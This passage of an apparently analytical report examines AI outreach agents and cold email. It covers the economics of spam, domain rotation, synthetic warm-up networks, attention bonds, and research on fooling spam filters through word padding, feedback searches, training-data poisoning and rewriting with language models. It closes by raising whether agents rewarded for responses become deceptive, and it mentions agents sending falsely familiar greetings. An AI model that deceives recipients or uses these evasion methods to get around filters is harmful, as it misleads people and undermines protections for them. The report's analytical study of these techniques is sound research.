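It could also misread its complaint rate. At 20% placement, 2,000 of the 10,000 copies of the familiar version reach the inbox and draw 12 complaints. Dividing by all 10,000 gives 0.12%, which looks acceptable. Resend advises senders to divide only by the number that reached the inbox, which gives the true rate of 0.6%.

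The example also depends on the false greeting annoying people. Google's guidelines forbid misleading content, and specifically subject lines that begin with "Re:" when the message isn't a reply. But Gmail can't check whether two people met last month. A recipient who believes the greeting has no reason to complain and may well write back, and if the practitioners are right about engagement, that reply improves the sender's standing. Filters that learn from recipients' reactions are good at suppressing mail that irritates people, but they have much less evidence to learn from when recipients don't notice a trick.

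The winning version is also still unsolicited. Google tells senders not to buy addresses or write to people who did not sign up. Taken literally, that excludes even the plain version. The industry disagrees about how strict to be. emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* compares two standards for unsolicited mail from AI agents. Spamhaus treats any bulk email without permission as spam, while the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG) focuses on mail disguised as personal correspondence. Spam Resource (2025) notes that M3AAWG's members include Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Apple. The two emails to JayJay, which openly said that an AI agent had sent them, would probably do better by M3AAWG's standard than by Spamhaus's.

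If filters make wanted mail the easiest way into an inbox, senders may turn to newsletters that people signed up for rather than to honest cold email. Cold outreach could shrink to the few recipients who are likely to welcome it.

### Leaving before the penalty arrives

All of this assumes that the sender is still using the same domain when its reputation falls. A sender who switches to a new domain after the first mailing keeps the 340 replies and never reaches the mailing that brings in 80.

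Platforms for cold email make this easier. Spamhaus describes services that create domains in bulk solely to send such mail, write personalised text with language models and interact with messages to fake engagement. In its November 2025 position, M3AAWG also objects to lookalike domains and to using many accounts to get around sending limits. US law also addresses false sender identities, but a new domain isn't necessarily a false identity.

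Dividing the mail among domains also makes complaints less informative. If the 8,500 inbox copies of the familiar version came from 50 domains, each domain would account for 170 copies and draw about one complaint on average. Roughly a third of the domains would draw none. To catch the sender, a provider would have to work out that the same sender was using all of the domains.

Google's rules block some of these routes. Google counts mail from a domain and its subdomains together, so a sender can't stay under the 5,000-message threshold by splitting mail among subdomains. A domain that reaches the threshold once permanently counts as a bulk sender, and Google enforces the rules faster on domains that are new to bulk sending. But Google counts each main domain separately, and senders below the threshold don't need DMARC or one-click unsubscribe. The 0.3% complaint limit applies to senders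 of every size, but as the 50 domains show, a rate based on one complaint means little.

Senders can also fake engagement to raise their reputation score. In an honest warm-up, a sender writes to people who asked for the mail and increases the volume as they respond. Harper (2026), in *Issue #259* of the newsletter *All About Email*, contrasts this with "synthetic warming", in which controlled mailboxes open, click and answer each other's messages. Vendors sell both under the same name, and Instantly's warm-up network is synthetic.

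The response to simulated engagement has become more organised. M3AAWG condemned the practice in its 2025 position, and on 3 September 2026 Validity launched Heatwave, a public blocklist of domains that show signs of it. The Agile Brand Guide's *Validity Launches Heatwave Blocklist to Combat Unethical Cold Email Practices* (2026) says the list is meant for mailbox providers and companies that send mail on behalf of others. Harper reports that the list contained more than a million domains on its first day. Validity records a domain's history of synthetic warming separately from its current cold outreach, and keeps that history on the list after the warming stops unless a review finds a mistake.

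A million listed domains show both that outsiders can detect the practice on a large scale and that senders could afford that many domains. Each mailbox provider decides whether to use Heatwave, and it is unknown how much weight any of them gives it.

Harper reports that Iverson regularly hears from senders who paid for warming or outreach services and ended up with a worse reputation than before. That counts against the vendors' promises, but satisfied customers have no reason to call a deliverability consultant, so we can't tell from his experience how often faked engagement works.

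### What a new identity costs

Whether filters make wanted mail the cheapest way in depends mostly on how much a new sender identity costs. In the example, a fresh domain brings 340 replies per mailing, compared with 170 for the reworded email. Changing domains is therefore worthwhile whenever a replacement that also reaches 85% placement costs less than the value of the extra 170 replies. If an average reply is worth $5 to the company, the limit is $850 per mailing.

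The registration fee is a small obstacle to changing domains, since an ordinary domain costs roughly ten dollars a year. The larger obstacle is the wait while the new domain sends small volumes and earns a record, for which Google gives no timetable. A provider may also connect the new domain with the old one and carry the bad reputation over. Faked engagement is an attempt to shorten the wait. If it works, it makes new domains easier to establish and changing them more attractive, so Heatwave matters mainly for that effect. A permanent listing seriously threatens a company that wants to keep its domain but hardly threatens a sender that planned to drop it in a month.

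The penalty for unwanted mail also differs greatly between senders. Google says that a high complaint rate harms delivery of every type of message a sender sends, so a firm that does outreach from the domain on its invoices puts those invoices at risk. For that firm, sending wanted mail is probably the easiest way to reach the inbox. Instantly advises sending from secondary domains, which avoids this risk, so an agent that follows the advice faces a much weaker penalty for the same email.

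## The case that the cost of sending decides the outcome

On the third view, the outcome depends on whether the extra replies a sender gets from a new domain are worth more than the domain's price. Unsolicited mail persists because senders do not pay for the attention they use, and neither better filters nor better-behaved agents change that.

Economists call such an unpaid cost an externality because it falls on someone other than the person making the decision. Suppose a message costs 5 cents to send and takes five seconds of the recipient's time, worth about 4 cents at $30 an hour. The sender has a reason to send any message that will probably bring in more than 5 cents. But a message that brings in 6 cents and does the recipient no good costs the two of them 9 cents together, and the recipient still bears 4 of those cents if the agent is honest.

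*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 of cost for every dollar of revenue. The ratio is rough, because it compares American costs with worldwide revenue, which makes it too low, and because the revenue figure rests on a few studies by computer scientists who infiltrated spammers' operations. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), by an economist who discussed the paper at a conference, put the spammers' benefit at around $300 million, which would lower the ratio to about 67.

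Cold email can look far better than this. In the invented campaign, recipients spend five seconds on each of the reworded version's 8,500 inbox copies, which adds up to about $350 worth of their time. The 170 replies are worth $850 to the company, at $5 each. The sender could pay recipients for their time and still have a reason to write. The economists' complaint applies more to the next 10,000 addresses on the list, which are less promising and just as cheap to reach.

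### What each sale has to pay for

A mailing is profitable if the share of messages that end in a sale, multiplied by the profit per sale, exceeds the cost of sending one message. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured that share for real spam. They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers, and changed the links in some of its emails to lead to a harmless copy of the spammers' site. Over 26 days, almost 350 million of these emails advertised an online pharmacy. Only 28 recipients reached the purchase page, and their orders would have totalled $2,731.88.

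That is one sale per 12.5 million emails. Spam delivery services charged a bit under $80 per million emails at the time, so hiring one for this mailing would have cost about $28,000, ten times what the mailing brought in. Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's operators were probably selling for themselves and did not pay the retail price. They also warned strongly against applying their sales rate to other campaigns.

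An outreach agent costs much more per message and needs far fewer messages per sale. Language model companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word. Suppose that in late 2026 the price is $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. These figures are illustrative, since prices vary widely between models.

1. The agent reads 20,000 tokens about a prospect, for 2 cents, and writes 1,000 tokens of notes and email, for 0.5 cents.
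2. A mailbox that costs $6 a month and sends 30 emails on each of 20 working days adds 1 cent per message.
3. If the sender abandons a $10 domain after that month, the domain adds another 1.7 cents, which brings the total to 5.2 cents.
4. At the average reply rate that Instantly reports, 3.43%, each reply costs about $1.50.
5. If one reply in ten leads to a sale, each sale costs about $15.

The table compares this with Storm's mailing at the retail price, and with a person who is paid $30 an hour, spends ten minutes on each email and gets the same response as the agent.

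| | Hired spam, 2008 | Person | Outreach agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per message | 0.008 cents | $5.03 | 5.2 cents |
| Messages per sale | 12.5 million | 292 | 292 |
| Profit needed per sale | $1,000 | $1,470 | $15 |

The calculation leaves out salespeople's time and the risk of fines, but it still explains an offer like the $20 research brief that Razzlo's agent pitched to JayJay. No one could afford to sell that by writing personal emails by hand. With an agent, the seller would have about $5 left to produce the brief.

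A firm that makes $1,000 on each sale after paying its salespeople breaks even at one sale per 200 messages when a person writes the emails, and at one per 19,000 when the agent does. With the agent, its response rate could fall by 98% and the mailing would still be profitable. The complaints in the earlier example cut inbox placement from 85% to 20%. That would raise the cost of a sale from $15 to about $64, so the seller of the $20 brief would lose money on every sale, while this firm would still keep most of its $1,000.

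Filters still matter because they raise the cost of reaching an inbox. If a filter stopped 99% of the agent's mail, each message that arrived would cost about $5, as much as ten minutes of a person's writing. Kanich and colleagues thought spammers' margins might be thin enough for new defences to hurt them, although earlier filters had led spammers to vary their messages and send more of them. Better filters can therefore make a difference. They plausibly work by making contact expensive, and they probably have to be much stricter to do so now that a researched message costs a few cents.

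### What effort used to tell the recipient

If each message costs $5 to send, a firm that gains $1,000 from a sale should write only to people with at least a 1 in 200 chance of buying. Someone who received a carefully researched email could therefore infer that the sender thought the odds were decent. If each message costs 5 cents, the same email implies odds of only 1 in 19,000.

Economists call this kind of evidence a costly signal, following Michael Spence's 1973 work. Such a signal is informative only if people who have what the receiver wants can send it at lower cost or gain more from sending it, so that others don't find it worth imitating.

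*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied what happened to such a signal on Freelancer.com, where workers compete for short jobs by submitting a price and a written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model scored proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on whether the writer had read the job post and tailored the text to it. Proposals that nearly duplicated the same worker's other applications got no credit for tailoring. Galdin and Silbert then estimated how much the score affected hiring, controlling for the worker's price, reputation, country and how quickly they found the job.

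Before ChatGPT came out, raising the score by one standard deviation helped a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. In the last four months of the data, the same increase was worth only $14.85. Higher scores had also predicted that a hired worker would finish the job with a five-star rating, but this link disappeared. Even the old signal had taken little effort, since workers spent about a minute and a half on average reading the post and applying.

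The platform introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023. Proposals written with it later averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among these AI-written proposals, the ones that took longer tended to score lower, so a high score no longer indicated effort.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals carried no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers still came out ahead by less than 1%, because a 5% fall in wages more than made up for hiring less able workers. These figures come from a model, and proposals in the real market had become less informative but still carried some information.

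Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined the same tool's launch using eight months of applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs. The correlation between tailoring and being contacted by the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so workers who still did their own tailoring got less credit for it. Employers relied more on work histories, and Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring. They also found that applications won more offers when workers spent longer editing the tool's drafts, so employers may still be able to see some of the effort.

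Recipients of cold email have the same difficulty telling who wrote the text. But employers on Freelancer.com had asked for applications and wanted to hire someone, so they had a reason to keep reading, while recipients of cold email can ignore strangers. Employers could also compare prices and work histories. A gatekeeper has mainly the sender's reputation and the recipient's existing contacts to go on, and a newcomer has no reputation and isn't among those contacts. Personal detail has probably lost value in cold email too, perhaps more than in job applications, but the dollar figures from Freelancer.com don't apply to email.

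### Computational postage

If writing no longer takes effort, sending could require computation instead. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that the sender's computer solve a puzzle for each message, as evidence that the sender thought it worth receiving. In a later version called hashcash, the computer combines the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number, and runs them through a hash function, which turns any text into a scrambled string of bits. The computer keeps changing the number until the string begins with enough zeros. Finding a string with *k* leading zeros takes about 2^*k* attempts, so each extra zero doubles the work, but the recipient can check the answer in one step.

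Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They assumed that a spammer's machine cost $1 a day to run and had to earn $1 a day in profit. If spammers could charge their customers 0.1 cents per email, as they once had, each machine would need to send 2,000 emails a day. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the puzzle for each email would have to take about 43 seconds to keep the machine below that.

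Spammers could also use hijacked machines and pay nothing for the computing. If they had a million such machines, reducing spam to 1% of legitimate mail would mean limiting each machine to 250 emails a day by requiring a 346-second puzzle for each email. An ordinary machine sent only about 60 a day, but usage varied a lot. Laurie and Clayton checked the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that the looser limit would have inconvenienced 5% of legitimate users, and the stricter one 13%, if applied hour by hour.

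Hashcash's inventor, Adam Back, objected that a scheme could require computational puzzles only for introductions. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, accepted that this might change the calculations but said it would add many complications. Debin Liu and Jean Camp later argued that the puzzles could work if some senders had to do more work than others. A post on CircleID replied that hijacked machines would still defeat them.

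Charging for introductions suits cold outreach because every first message is an introduction. But the price would now be far too low. At Laurie and Clayton's rate of $1 a day, 346 seconds of computing costs 0.4 cents, and the agent in the example already spends 2.5 cents per message on its language model.

A higher flat charge per message could make manipulation worse. In the invented campaign, with replies worth $5 each, the sender earns 7 cents per message from the plain version, 8.5 cents from the reworded version and 17 cents from the version with a falsely familiar greeting. After 5.2 cents of costs, that leaves 1.8, 3.3 and 11.8 cents. An additional charge of 5 cents would therefore make both truthful versions unprofitable but leave the false greeting profitable, at least until complaints reduced how often it reached the inbox.

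### Attention bonds

Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, make a similar criticism of taxes on email, which can block valuable messages and let harmful ones through. They propose an attention bond instead. The recipient sets a price, and a stranger has to put that amount at risk to deliver a first message. The recipient can keep the money if the message was unwelcome or return it if not.

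If the bond is *B* and the chance of a welcome is *w*, the sender expects to lose (1 − *w*) × *B*. With a bond of 50 cents, a charity whose appeal is welcome to four recipients in five expects to lose 10 cents per message, while a sender welcome to one in twenty expects to lose 47.5 cents. This restores something like the old signal, because the bond is cheap only for senders who can reasonably expect a welcome. *Information Asymmetry and Thwarting Spam* (2004), an earlier paper by the same authors, argues that in some cases recipients would do better with a bond than with a perfect, free filter, because a bond can pay them for reading an unwanted message and a filter can only spare them from it.

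In 2006 Van Alstyne had payments of a few cents in mind, according to BU Today's *How to kill spam dead in its tracks*. In the example, payments of that size would make the $20 research brief unprofitable, since it makes a profit of less than 2 cents per message. The firm that makes $1,000 on a sale expects to earn $3.43 from each message and would keep sending even if it lost every 50-cent bond. An economist could call this a success, since the recipient gets more than the attention was worth, but someone who wants fewer sales emails would probably disagree. Van Alstyne similarly predicted that plans by Yahoo and AOL to charge bulk senders for direct access to inboxes would reduce deceptive mail but increase unsolicited commercial mail.

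Bonds also work poorly against successful deception, because a recipient who believes a false claim like "Good to see you again last month" has no more reason to keep the bond than to report the message as spam. Recipients could cheat too, by keeping the money for messages they were glad to get or by setting up addresses just to collect bonds. A critic on the blog *Internet and e-mail policy and practice* thought the system would cost billions of dollars to build and that people would hate it for the constant fraud and scams.

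*Using uncensored communication channels to divert spam traffic* (Chiao and MacKie-Mason, 2012) suggests drawing advertisers away from the inbox by giving them an open channel. This might suit sellers whose customers are looking for them. An outreach agent mostly seeks people who aren't shopping, so it would have little reason to leave the inbox.

Freelancer.com offers some evidence on paid contact because it limits how many applications workers can send and charges for a higher limit. Cui and colleagues report that free members got 6 a month, while an $8.95 plan that included the AI writing tool allowed up to 100, or about 9 cents each for a worker who used them all. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average number of applications per job still rose from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards. Growth in the number of workers may explain part of this, and workers pay nothing extra per application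 until they reach their limit. A charge on every message would be a better test, but this suggests that a small subscription fee won't hold down volume when writing takes almost no effort.

### Wanted senders with little money

One objection to charging for contact is that a sender's ability to pay is a poor guide to whether the recipient wants the message. A tenant with a story for a housing reporter may have no money to risk. If the bond is 50 cents per message, a charity that writes to 10,000 strangers needs $5,000 in advance, and it loses $1,000 even if four in five welcome the appeal. A firm that stands to make $1,000 on each sale can treat the same bond as a minor expense.

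Recipients could make exceptions. The reporter might set the price at zero, but outreach agents working for publicists could then write for free too. Waiving the bond for known organisations would help large charities more than new ones.

Free sending also shuts out newcomers, though less visibly. Cui and colleagues warn that employers' greater reliance on work histories may favour established workers. A gatekeeper that relies on sender reputation and existing contacts similarly favours established senders. A bond that most recipients would return may hinder an unknown charity less than a filter that hides its appeal from all of them.

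## Does rewriting a message still get it past a filter?

In the invented campaign, rewording an email raised its inbox placement from 70% to 85%. Rewording can help that much only if the filter gives a lot of weight to the text. Many filters did in the early 2000s, and researchers could count how many extra words it took to fool them. Recent tests with language models have produced some high evasion rates, but mostly against filters that had very little information about the sender.

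### How a naive Bayes filter scores a message

A naive Bayes filter learns from mail that people have sorted into spam and wanted mail. For each word, it divides how often the word appears in spam by how often it appears in wanted mail, and a higher ratio is stronger evidence of spam. To score a new message, the filter multiplies the odds that any incoming message is spam by the ratio for each word in the message.

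The table gives invented frequencies for three words. Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the starting odds are 1 to 1, and the filter blocks any message whose odds of being spam are above 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of wanted mail containing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| guarantee | 8% | 1% | 8 |
| discount | 6% | 2% | 3 |
| meeting | 2% | 8% | 1/4 |

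An email that contains "guarantee" and "discount" has odds of 8 × 3 = 24 to 1 (96%) of being spam, so the filter blocks it. The sender could add the word "meeting", which cuts the odds to 6 to 1 (86%), or replace "guarantee" with a word that is equally common in spam and legitimate mail, which cuts them to 3 to 1 (75%). Either change gets the email through without improving the offer.

The method is "naive" because it treats each word as independent evidence, even though words like "guarantee" and "discount" tend to appear together. In practice, programs add the logarithms of the ratios, which gives the same decision and assigns every word a fixed positive or negative weight. A filter can also weight details from the header, the normally hidden lines that record a message's route and sending software. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000), in *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam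 filtering*, concluded that the method needed additional safeguards when they took into account the harm of losing wanted mail.

### Padding spam with innocent words

Spammers tried to get past filters by padding their messages with random words. Graham-Cumming tested this in 2004 on POPFile, a Bayesian filter, and only 0.04% of the padded messages got through (*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, 2006). Spammers had already used so many random words that a filter was more likely to have processed such a word in spam than in wanted mail.

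That same year, Wittel and Wu tested two other filters in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*. They took one short spam message that both filters recognised, added between 10 and 400 words to it, and generated 1,000 versions at each length. CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes did much worse, particularly when the added words were common English ones. With 100 of these, it classified 943 of the 1,000 versions as wanted mail. With 100 words from a full dictionary, it classified none as wanted but almost all as unsure. Training SpamBayes on the original spam message reduced the 943 only to 735.

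One spam message is weak evidence for a general conclusion. Graham-Cumming also reports criticism that the message had almost no header, so the filters lacked evidence they would normally use. Neither filter had a record of the sender's past behaviour.

The clearest measurements come from Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that volunteer Hotmail users had labeled. One used naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, a related method that adjusts all the word weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Both used text and header details, but neither had a running reputation score for the sender. Lowd and Meek then worked out how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

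| How the sender chose the words | Test messages sent to the filter | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | None | Padding backfired | Padding backfired |
| Common in ordinary English, rare in spam | None | 112 | 149 |
| Feedback from a quick search | 3,083 and 4,262 | 59 | 20 |
| Feedback from a thorough search | 61,982 and 68,987 | 29 | 9 |

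Choosing words without feedback could work, but the sender had to guess which sample of ordinary English to use. News articles gave the best word list against the naive Bayes filter and the worst against the maximum entropy filter, which took 735 of those words to evade. A sender who could see which test messages the filter blocked did not have to guess, and could find the words that influenced it most.

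On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter at the same rate of false positives. But it was much easier to fool when attackers had feedback, so accuracy on ordinary mail was a poor guide to how well a filter would withstand an attack.

The thorough attack made the naive Bayes filter block 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter over 99% less. After Lowd and Meek retrained the filters on mail that included the attack, both blocked almost as much spam as they had before it. However, they tested the retrained filters against the same word lists used in retraining. They say the real benefit depends on whether a filter can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

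### Where a sender gets feedback

Graham-Cumming had also tried an attack with feedback, sending 10,000 padded spam messages to one user, each with an invisible image like those outreach software uses to count opens. A second filter learned which added words appeared in the messages that got through, and eventually found a small set that worked. Blocking remote images would have stopped the attack. Graham-Cumming concluded that filters had to deny spammers feedback and retrain regularly.

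Denying feedback is much harder now, because placement tests give a sender the kind of answer that Lowd and Meek's attack needed.

These answers are cheap but slow to collect. In the earlier example, a mailbox and a disposable domain cost 2.7 cents per message, so 3,083 test messages would cost about $83 and 61,982 would cost about $1,700. At 30 messages a day from each mailbox, the longer search would take 100 mailboxes about three weeks. The provider might retrain its filter in that time, and the tests would affect the reputation of the domains that sent them.

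Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to run 100,000 tests to get 10 million emails through a filter, but they thought even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. A company with a few thousand prospects is therefore unlikely to run that many tests by itself, but a vendor that sends mail for many customers could use the same results for all of them.

Information about recipients has also become easier to get. In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham argued, in a passage Graham-Cumming quotes, that spammers would need words unusually common in a particular person's mail, such as friends' names and terms from work, and had no way to find them. An outreach agent that reads a prospect's website can find at least the work terms. The two agents that wrote to JayJay did this to make their emails relevant, but the same words would also lower the spam score in a filter trained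 on one person's mail.

### Corrupting what a filter learns

A sender can also attack a filter through the mail it learns from. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed how this could ruin SpamBayes, which scored the words and headers of messages but kept no provider-wide record of senders. The attack emails contained tens of thousands of ordinary words. Once the filter had trained on these emails as examples of spam, it treated those words as suspicious and began to block wanted mail.

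With 101 attack emails among about 10,000 training messages (1%), most users would have gained nothing from keeping the filter. But the attack emails were so long that when they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined, which should make them easy to spot.

Nelson and colleagues also tried to hide particular emails, as a company might do to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid. With 300 attack emails, guessing 30% of the words in each target email changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

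In these experiments, the filter always trained on the attack emails as spam. Nelson and colleagues noted that attackers could do more if the filter trained on their emails as wanted mail, because spam could then reach people's inboxes. Instantly's warm-up network similarly gives reputation systems false evidence that people want a customer's mail. This form of poisoning is much more useful to an outreach vendor than breaking the filter.

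### Rewriting whole messages

Spammers avoided word scores by putting their text in images, until filter developers wrote software that could read the text or recognise copies of the same picture. Spammers then distorted the letters and speckled the background, which also made the messages harder for people to read. Padding an email with stray words has a similar drawback, since a reader who sees a hundred of them is unlikely to trust the offer.

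A language model can avoid this problem by changing most of the wording while keeping the message readable. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) tested this on SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, with its default settings. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rephrase spam from a public collection that was almost 20 years old. They tested messages both with their original headers and with only basic fields such as the date, sender and subject. They also anonymised the addresses, which left little for a reputation check to use.

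| | Original header | Basic header |
|---|---|---|
| Spam the filter missed before any rewriting | 38.3% | 91% |
| Caught spam that got through after a language model rewrote it | 9.4% | 73.7% |
| Caught spam that got through after simple word replacement | 0.4% | 0% |

Josten and Weis emphasise the 73.7% and conclude that rewording has a great effect on the filter. But that figure comes from only 137 emails, because SpamAssassin had already missed most of the spam with basic headers. They also give 95.8%, which includes the spam that the filter had missed before rewording. With the original headers, the filter still caught more than nine in ten rewritten messages. The two conditions used different sets of emails, so comparing them doesn't give an exact measure of how much the headers helped, but the difference is large.

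The study's most useful result for outreach may be that replacing suspicious words with milder ones achieved almost nothing, while rewriting whole passages worked much better and cost only 0.17 cents per email. GPT-3.5 refused about a fifth to a quarter of the requests, and GPT-4o blocked nearly 95%. A model would have much less reason to refuse to reword a lawful sales email.

Neither kind of header is typical of current outreach. Messages an agent sends from an ordinary Google or Microsoft mailbox have complete headers without the technical oddities of old spam. Their text could therefore affect the filter's decision more than it did in the test with original headers, unless the filter also has information about the domain.

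### Neural filters and the age of their training data

Added text can also fool filters based on neural networks. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, trained GPT-2 and BERT, two early language models, to recognise spam from the subject and text alone. They then added words and sentences chosen by studying a different, simpler filter. When the additions came at the start of the email, all the spam got through. When they came after the first sentence, 27% to 53% got through. At the end, they let through only about 1% to 12%, not much more than without an attack.

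Tang and Li's explanation is that a language model's reading of the first words affects how it interprets the rest. But their filters read only the first 32 tokens of each email, about two dozen words, which may be a simpler explanation. Text added at the start would have pushed most of the spam past that limit, and text added at the end would often have gone unread. The 100% evasion rate may therefore be a poor guide to how a filter that reads the whole message would perform.

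Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) tested six neural filters in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, again on text alone, without sender reputation. On a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, the filters were 97% to 99% accurate before any attack. Replacing the most influential words with synonyms left accuracy at 94% to 97%. Deleting such words lowered it to between 65% and 86%, but Hotoğlu and colleagues chose them using scores from one of the filters, which is another form of feedback.

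Accuracy fell much further on emails that GPT-3.5 had written from scratch, half of them spam and half ordinary mail. Five of the six filters classified only 32% to 46% of these emails correctly, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The sixth, a small pretrained language model called DistilBERT, classified 71% correctly.

This result may overstate how well AI-written spam evades filters, because the filters had learned from the mail of a company that collapsed in 2001 and would probably have struggled with recent mail from people too. Hotoğlu and colleagues did not test recent human-written emails, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from AI writing and how much from old training data. The filters also mistook some ordinary AI-written mail for spam, so the result partly reflects false positives.

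Defenders can use language models to keep training data up to date. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes a phishing detector whose data include AI-written paraphrases and personalised messages. *EvoMail* (2025) trains a filter against a built-in attacker that generates evasive messages. The filter learns from the messages it misses and keeps condensed records of them. Over ten rounds, its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged mail that was spam with the share of spam that was flagged, rose from 0.78 to almost 0.89.

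EvoMail was only slightly more accurate than a BERT filter overall, at 92.8% compared with 92.0%. On kinds of attack that neither had seen in training, its F1 score was 0.83 and BERT's was 0.77. EvoMail's overall score fell by about five points without its record of past failures, so the practice against an attacker probably helped.

Unlike those of the other filters in these tests, EvoMail's inputs include sender reputation and domain age. But its tests used public collections and synthetic attacks, which can't reproduce a mailbox provider's running record of complaints from millions of people. The results are therefore better evidence that frequent retraining helps than that reputation does.

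EvoMail's attacker is also the closest thing in these studies to an agent rewarded for inbox placement. Its reward rises when a message evades the filter and differs from earlier attacks. But it can query the filter freely, and because it has nothing to sell, it can make changes that would ruin a sales email.

### How much spam AI writes

Spammers were already using language models to write emails before these studies appeared. Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, examined hundreds of thousands of emails that the security company Barracuda had detected as spam or attacks. They used software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, and checked its error rate on emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because people wrote nearly all of those themselves.

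Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that by April 2025 AI wrote 51% of the spam and 14% of the emails in business email compromise, a fraud in which the sender typically asks a senior employee to transfer money. These figures are more than a year and a half old and the share was still rising, so it is probably higher now.

The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than those written by people, but were no more urgent. Some of the spam appeared to be reworded versions of the same message, which Barracuda compares to A/B testing. In TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, Hao says attackers mainly use AI to evade spam filters and reduce errors. Columbia Engineering quotes him as saying they use it to improve their emails rather than to change strategy.

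These motives are guesses from the text of the emails. Barracuda had detected every message in the sample, so the data can't show how often rewriting got spam past its filter. If AI-written spam evaded detection more often than other spam, the sample would understate how much spam is AI-written.

AI rewriting removes familiar spam phrases, but the study suggests it can also leave traces of the model that wrote the text, which a filter could learn to recognise. These traces would become less useful for identifying spam as more people use AI to write wanted mail, because that mail would contain them too.

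In 2025 the security company SentinelOne described AkiraBot, a case closer to automated outreach. The program promoted search-engine optimisation services to small businesses through the contact forms and chat boxes on their websites. It used an OpenAI model to write a different message for each site, based on what the business did. SentinelOne reported that AkiraBot had targeted more than 400,000 websites since September 2024 and had successfully sent messages to at least 80,000 of them.

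Varying the text made AkiraBot's messages harder to recognise as copies, but sending them through contact forms also helped. A contact form usually forwards messages from the website's own server, so they reach the owner's spam filter from a familiar sender instead of the spammer's domain. We therefore can't tell from AkiraBot how well rewriting alone would have worked.

### What laboratory rates say about Gmail and Outlook

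Most of the laboratory filters classified messages almost entirely by their contents. A large mailbox provider also has a record of the sender, and the naive Bayes example shows why that record matters. Suppose a good record divides the odds of spam by 20 and a bad record multiplies them by 20. As before, the original email contains "guarantee" and "discount", the reworded one replaces "guarantee" with a neutral word, and the filter blocks any email whose odds of being spam are above 9 to 1.

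| Sender's record | Odds for the original email | Odds for the reworded email | Effect of rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.2 to 1 | 0.15 to 1 | None, since both get through |
| None | 24 to 1 | 3 to 1 | Gets the email through |
| Bad | 480 to 1 | 60 to 1 | None, since the filter blocks both |

Google and Microsoft do not publish such weights, and their filters are more complicated. But in any filter that combines evidence about the text and the sender, rewording matters most when the evidence about the sender is weak. Outreach agents often send from new secondary domains, so the evidence about them is more likely to be weak than the evidence about an established company using its main domain.

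A new domain can be suspicious in itself. If using one more than tripled the odds that an email was spam, the filter would block the reworded email too. This is one reason senders use warm-up networks to fake a good record. Faking a record and rewriting the text can each make up for a weakness in the other.

Rephrasing phishing emails with a language model substantially reduced detection in *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024), according to *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025). The 2024 study tested Gmail's spam filter, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint, a commercial email security product. Wording therefore probably still mattered to Gmail in 2024, at least for phishing. It is much less clear how far the result applies to sales emails from authenticated domains, or to Gmail as it works now.

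Unspam Email's finding that content scores no longer predict inbox placement doesn't contradict this. A content score is an outside company's estimate of how a filter will react to the text, and a poor estimate won't predict placement even if the filter gives the text considerable weight.

Hotoğlu and colleagues cite a claim that Gmail blocks 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. That figure isn't much help with outreach either, because it is an average over all the junk that Gmail receives. Carefully written emails from real companies could get through much more often without noticeably changing the average.

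The laboratory results show that a filter is vulnerable if it relies on fixed word scores and lets senders see its decisions. They don't provide an evasion rate that applies to Gmail or Outlook. There appears to be no public test from 2026 of rewritten email on a live commercial filter, and none of the tests described here measured how rewriting affects placement in Outlook.

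## Do agents rewarded for a response become deceptive?

Researchers have tested rewards for a response more directly than rewards for inbox placement. Several groups have trained language models on an audience's reactions and then counted how often the models' messages were false. But the audiences were almost always other language models, and none of these experiments used email.

### Selling to simulated customers

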